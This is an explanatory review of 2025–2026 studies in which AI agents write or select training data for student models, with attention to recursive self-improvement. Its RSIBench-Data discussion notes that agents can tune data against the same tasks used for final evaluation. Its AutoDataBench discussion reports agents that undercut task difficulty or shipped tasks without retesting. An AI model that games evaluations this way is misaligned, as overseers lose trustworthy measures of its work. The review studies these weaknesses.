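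The study also measured how closely the new questions resembled the ones they were written from. When the selected questions were hard for the student on average, the teacher's new questions were too. But the difficulty of an individual question was only weakly related to the difficulty of the one written from it. Showing GPT-4o the coat question may therefore produce a problem that the student finds easy, or one that is hard for another reason. A teacher has to write many examples before its choice of failures has a dependable effect.

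For three of the datasets, the researchers assumed that the teacher's solutions were correct, since GPT-4o scored between 92% and 99% on them. For the Game of 24, the teacher was OpenAI's o3-mini, which solved only 22.6% of the puzzles. However, it could build new puzzles by working backwards from a known solution, and a program could check the arithmetic. The student reached 85.0% after training on 6,000 examples, so a teacher can train a student to outperform it when there is a reliable way to check the answers. DataEnvGym's supplied teachers for mathematics and images have no such check.

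Kessler and colleagues used small test sets, with between 200 and 500 questions, but their repeated runs and equal amounts of data make their study better evidence than DataEnvGym's own experiments that a student's performance should guide what a teacher writes. The study supports that premise more than it supports the design of DataEnvGym's teachers, because its teacher rewrites questions chosen by a formula or a judge, without seeing the student's answers. DataEnvGym's Open-Ended teacher also reads the wrong answer and tries to diagnose the error. The With State and No State teachers differ both in the questions they start with and in whether they see the student's answers, so the advantage of 3.50 points could come entirely from better starting questions. To find out whether the diagnosis helps, a researcher would have to give GPT-4o the same failed questions with and without the student's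 answers.

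## Whether agents can automate model improvement by writing data

Khan and colleagues presented DataEnvGym as a foundation for "automated model improvement". This is one part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. DataEnvGym automates finding a model's weaknesses and writing data to correct them. The teacher, GPT-4o, is much larger than the student models it writes data for, and a run improves only the student. The process would be recursive only if the improved student took over as teacher, or if the teacher wrote data for its own successor.

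Either would be harder than what DataEnvGym tested, because the teacher might no longer be more knowledgeable than the student. Even with small students, average gains were much smaller when the weaker GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o as the teacher. In 2026, several groups tested whether newer agents could write training data reliably, and in one experiment a model taught a copy of itself.

### Tasks built around a student's failures

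*Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, May 2026) applied the idea to models that operate a computer by looking at the screen and deciding where to click and what to type. In its system, LearnWeak, a teacher with 32 billion parameters and a student with 7 or 8 billion attempt the same tasks in a program such as a spreadsheet or a photo editor. The system keeps the tasks that only the teacher completes, since the teacher's success shows that they are possible. It summarises the student's failures in a report, which it uses to generate new tasks. Training then favours the teacher's action over the student's wherever the two differ. Across eight applications on the OSWorld benchmark, the two students' average success rates rose by 11.6 and 11.1 percentage points, to 62.2% and 48.7%.

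LearnWeak also provides some evidence that diagnosis helps, an effect that DataEnvGym's comparison could not isolate. On four of the applications, the larger student averaged 40.7% before training. After several rounds of task generation, it reached 45.7% without the report on its failures and 55.2% with it. A report on a different student's failures helped less and sometimes lowered the score. In the two applications that Kim and colleagues checked, results peaked partway through the rounds and then fell.

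*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, tested each new question by comparing the scores of a strong and a weak model. An agent running on Kimi K2.6, a large language model, wrote questions about computer science papers. Two other models, with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters, answered each question three times. The agent kept a question only if the large model averaged at least 65%, the small one averaged below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. It needed between six and seven attempts per accepted question, mostly because its early attempts were too easy.

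The first legal questions had the opposite problem. They were so hard that the small model often scored zero on every attempt, which gives reinforcement learning no useful signal, so the agent made them easier. After training on 2,800 of the revised questions, the small model scored 0.441 on a legal benchmark, compared with 0.377 after training on the same number of questions generated from a single prompt. The untrained large model scored 0.404.

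Kulikov and colleagues also had Kimi K2.6 revise the instructions given to the question-writing agent. Over 233 rounds, the share of the agent's questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. In this limited form of recursion, a model improved the system that makes training data while its own parameters stayed the same.

### Four teachers and one student

Meng and colleagues posted RSIBench-Data in July. It names DataEnvGym as one of its two closest predecessors but, unlike DataEnvGym, forbids agents from training the student on test material.

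Four agents each taught the same student, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that had not been finetuned into an assistant. Each agent had 16 hours and a $500 training budget per benchmark. It decided what the student should learn, assembled the examples and chose a few training settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generated any worked solutions or records of tool use that were needed, for all four agents. Unlike in DataEnvGym, where each round continues from the last, every attempt trained a fresh copy of the original student, so a bad batch of data could not harm the next attempt.

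Three of the six benchmarks are versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of tasks the student solved with each teacher.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
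|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.00 | 46.00 | 35.00 | 33.00 | 42.00 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.00 | 5.00 | 22.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.00 | 56.00 | 52.00 | 65.00 | 64.00 |
| AIME 2026 | 30.00 | 40.83 | 49.17 | 53.33 | 33.33 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.12 | 10.11 | 5.62 | 20.22 | 12.36 |

Twenty of the 24 trained students beat the untrained one. The largest rise, from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified, is far too large to be due to chance. Part of it, though, may come from a raw model learning how to use the tools at all. On GPQA, where the untrained student already did well, two agents raised the score slightly and two lowered it.

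The smaller differences mean little because Meng and colleagues ran each combination of agent and benchmark once, and four of the benchmarks had only 100 tasks. On GPQA, the student Sonnet 5 chose scored 64% during the search and 52% in the final evaluation, on the same questions. Using the same tasks for the search and the final evaluation is another weakness. An agent cannot train the student on those tasks, but it can keep adjusting its data until the score on them rises, so the results do not show how well the student would do on new ones. DataEnvGym's mathematics test probably had a similar problem.

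The benchmark also recorded whether agents got better at teaching over time. In 14 of the 24 searches, a later version of the student beat the first. Twenty-three searches continued after reaching their best score. Of those, 18 ended with a lower score and five matched it.

The figure of 18 overstates the failure somewhat, because the last version can only match the best or fall below it, and an agent may stop because its latest attempt went badly. But if feedback steadily improved the data, the last version would often be the best, and only one search in 24 first reached its highest score at the end. Progress could also be abrupt. On AIME, the students that Sonnet 5 trained stayed below 15%, half the untrained score, for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. As well as writing good data, an agent therefore needs to save its best checkpoint (a stored version of the student) and judge when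 to stop.

In a separate run, Kimi K2.6 trained a copy of itself, again with Claude Opus 4.8 available to generate examples. The untrained copy solved 33% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The first trained version to be scored solved 8%, because the program that prepared the examples had dropped the results of the tool calls. After the agent fixed this, lengthened the examples and trained more gently, the score rose to 21%. Using ten of the model's own successful attempts as training data lowered it to 16%.

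Kimi K2.6 then tested whether training itself was lowering the score. It trained a copy for a single step on one example of 39 tokens, which left the model almost unchanged. This copy scored 22%, the highest of the run, and a model trained on a final batch of real data scored 21%. The score therefore rose from 8% to 22% because the agent repaired its own mistakes and then hardly trained the model at all. The almost unchanged copy also scored 11 points below the untrained model, so chance or some difference in test conditions may explain part of the shortfall. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model was already too capable at these tasks for the agent to find data that would improve it. That is a serious obstacle for recursive self-improvement, which has to work on models that are already good.

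### Scoring a single task without training

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, removed training from the test altogether. In this benchmark, from September, an agent writes one task for a student, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and receives a score for the task itself. The agent starts from one of 24 existing tasks in command-line work, scientific computing or office administration, together with records of six attempts by the student. It has 45 minutes to write a new task of the same type, including a program that checks the result. The student then attempts the new task six times. The score is

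score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight defects, such as a checking program that accepts wrong answers or a task that repeats the original with different names and numbers, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the student solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise, on the reasoning that a student learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Six attempts give only a coarse measure, so a task that the student solves half the time on average still has a one-in-eight chance of being rejected.

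Quality depends on a hidden list of behaviours that another model, Claude Opus 5, drew up from the student's attempts at the original. An entry might be a tendency to settle a conflict between two sources by their dates without reading which one overrides the other. If the list has N entries and the new task leads the student into c of those situations, then

quality = min(1, c / ⌈0.6N⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five entries, a task needs three for full marks. Luo and colleagues did not ask for all of them because, in an early run, every task that covered the whole list turned out to be a copy of the original.

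In one original task, the student had to find an email from a particular customer and post a summary in a support channel. It succeeded in all six attempts. Kimi K3, one of the five agents tested, turned this into a job for an engineer starting a morning shift. The student had to read ten overnight alerts, work out which incidents later emails had closed, and report only the critical ones that were still open. It succeeded in two of six attempts. The new task had no disqualifying defect and covered enough of the hidden list, so it scored 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

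Suppose the student solves a problem three times in six, and an agent writes a new version by changing only the names and figures. The student would probably solve the new version about as often and make the same mistakes, so two of the three terms would be 1. But the gate rejects the new version as a copy, so the score is 0 × 1 × 1 = 0.

The next table shows the agents' results over two attempts at each original. The gate and quality columns cover only tasks that passed the earlier checks.

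| Agent | Suitable difficulty | Passed the gate | Quality | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

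The agents were good at targeting the student's weaknesses but poor at setting a task's difficulty. Some added a condition that made the task hard, then made it easy again by explaining the condition in the instructions for fairness. Others ran the student once, made a large change to the task and delivered it without testing again. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only agent writing tasks for itself, hit the right difficulty most often, but seven of its 12 suitable tasks failed the gate. Luo and colleagues point out that the easiest way to match the original task's difficulty is to stay close to it.

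Kimi K3 wrote suitable tasks more often when it had 180 minutes instead of 45, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent has to run the student to find out how hard a draft is, and the extra time allows more runs. The longer test also used the model's highest reasoning setting, so time may not account for the whole increase. A usable task cost about the same as before, at $12.62.

### Student gain or acceptance tests

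These two benchmarks reflect a disagreement about how to score an agent that writes data. Luo and colleagues argue for judging each task separately because companies commission, inspect and pay for training data that way. A training run gives one score for a whole batch. When a student in DataEnvGym improved after training on 752 mathematics problems, the score did not identify which problems helped. In RSIBench-Data, the result also depends on the training settings and on the material Claude Opus 4.8 wrote.

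However, an acceptance test can pass a task that teaches the student nothing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether a task that exposes a weakness produces data that repairs it. An acceptance test can also reject useful data. Many of the answers in Self-Instruct were faulty, yet training on them greatly improved GPT-3.

Autodata is the best evidence on how the two measures relate, because its agent applied acceptance tests to individual questions and Kulikov and colleagues then trained students on the accepted ones. Those students did better in computer science, law and scientific reasoning than students trained on an equal number of ordinary generated questions. The margin was small in scientific reasoning, where the gain on an outside benchmark of science and mathematics problems was 1.04 points compared with 0.67. Checking each question's difficulty therefore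 seems to predict usefulness to some extent. If the purpose is to improve a model, its score on unseen questions has to be the deciding measure. Acceptance tests are better at showing what a teacher does wrong, since a student's score alone would not have shown that these agents struggled mainly to get the difficulty right.

### Results from October and November 2026

Two studies in October added the unseen final tests that RSIBench-Data lacked, although their agents mainly chose or arranged existing data instead of writing it. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a student in mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science at once. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised scores on unseen questions by an average of 2.3 points, but two of its students lost more than four points in mathematics. In seven of nine agent-student pairs, the best round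 was not the last, a pattern also seen in RSIBench-Data.

*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics data selected by agents with randomly selected data. On four unseen benchmarks, student models trained on the agents' selection scored 5.85 points higher when one correct answer among several attempts counted as success, and 1.71 points higher when every attempt counted. The agents kept raising the score that guided their search, but scores on unseen questions did not always rise with it.

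Agents may also write no data even when they are free to do so. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) let a GPT-5.5 agent freely change a student model's training data. Over 32 rounds, the agent wrote no examples and only adjusted the proportions of existing categories. Its best result came in round nine. A later version added a separate agent to write examples of whatever was missing and a program to check each one. This addition raised the best scores on two instruction-following tests by 3.4 and 2.9 points.

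The strongest models of December 2026 may do better than the agents in RSIBench-Data and AutoDataBench, which are older. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their success rate was 79% at checking training runs and 25% at complex code for running models.

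In a November study, *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the teacher itself, which DataEnvGym permits but does not do with the teachers it supplies. They finetuned GLM-5.3 on 350 records of agents carrying out model-training experiments. GLM-5.3 first graded the decisions in the records, and during finetuning it read the poor ones but was not trained to imitate them. Its score rose from 36.56 to 48.24 on PostTrainBench, which scores an agent by the performance of a model it trains with limited resources. Training GLM-5.3 to imitate all the decisions, including the poor ones, gave 45.61, so most of the improvement came from the records rather than the grading. The study did not have the improved GLM-5.3 train its own successor.
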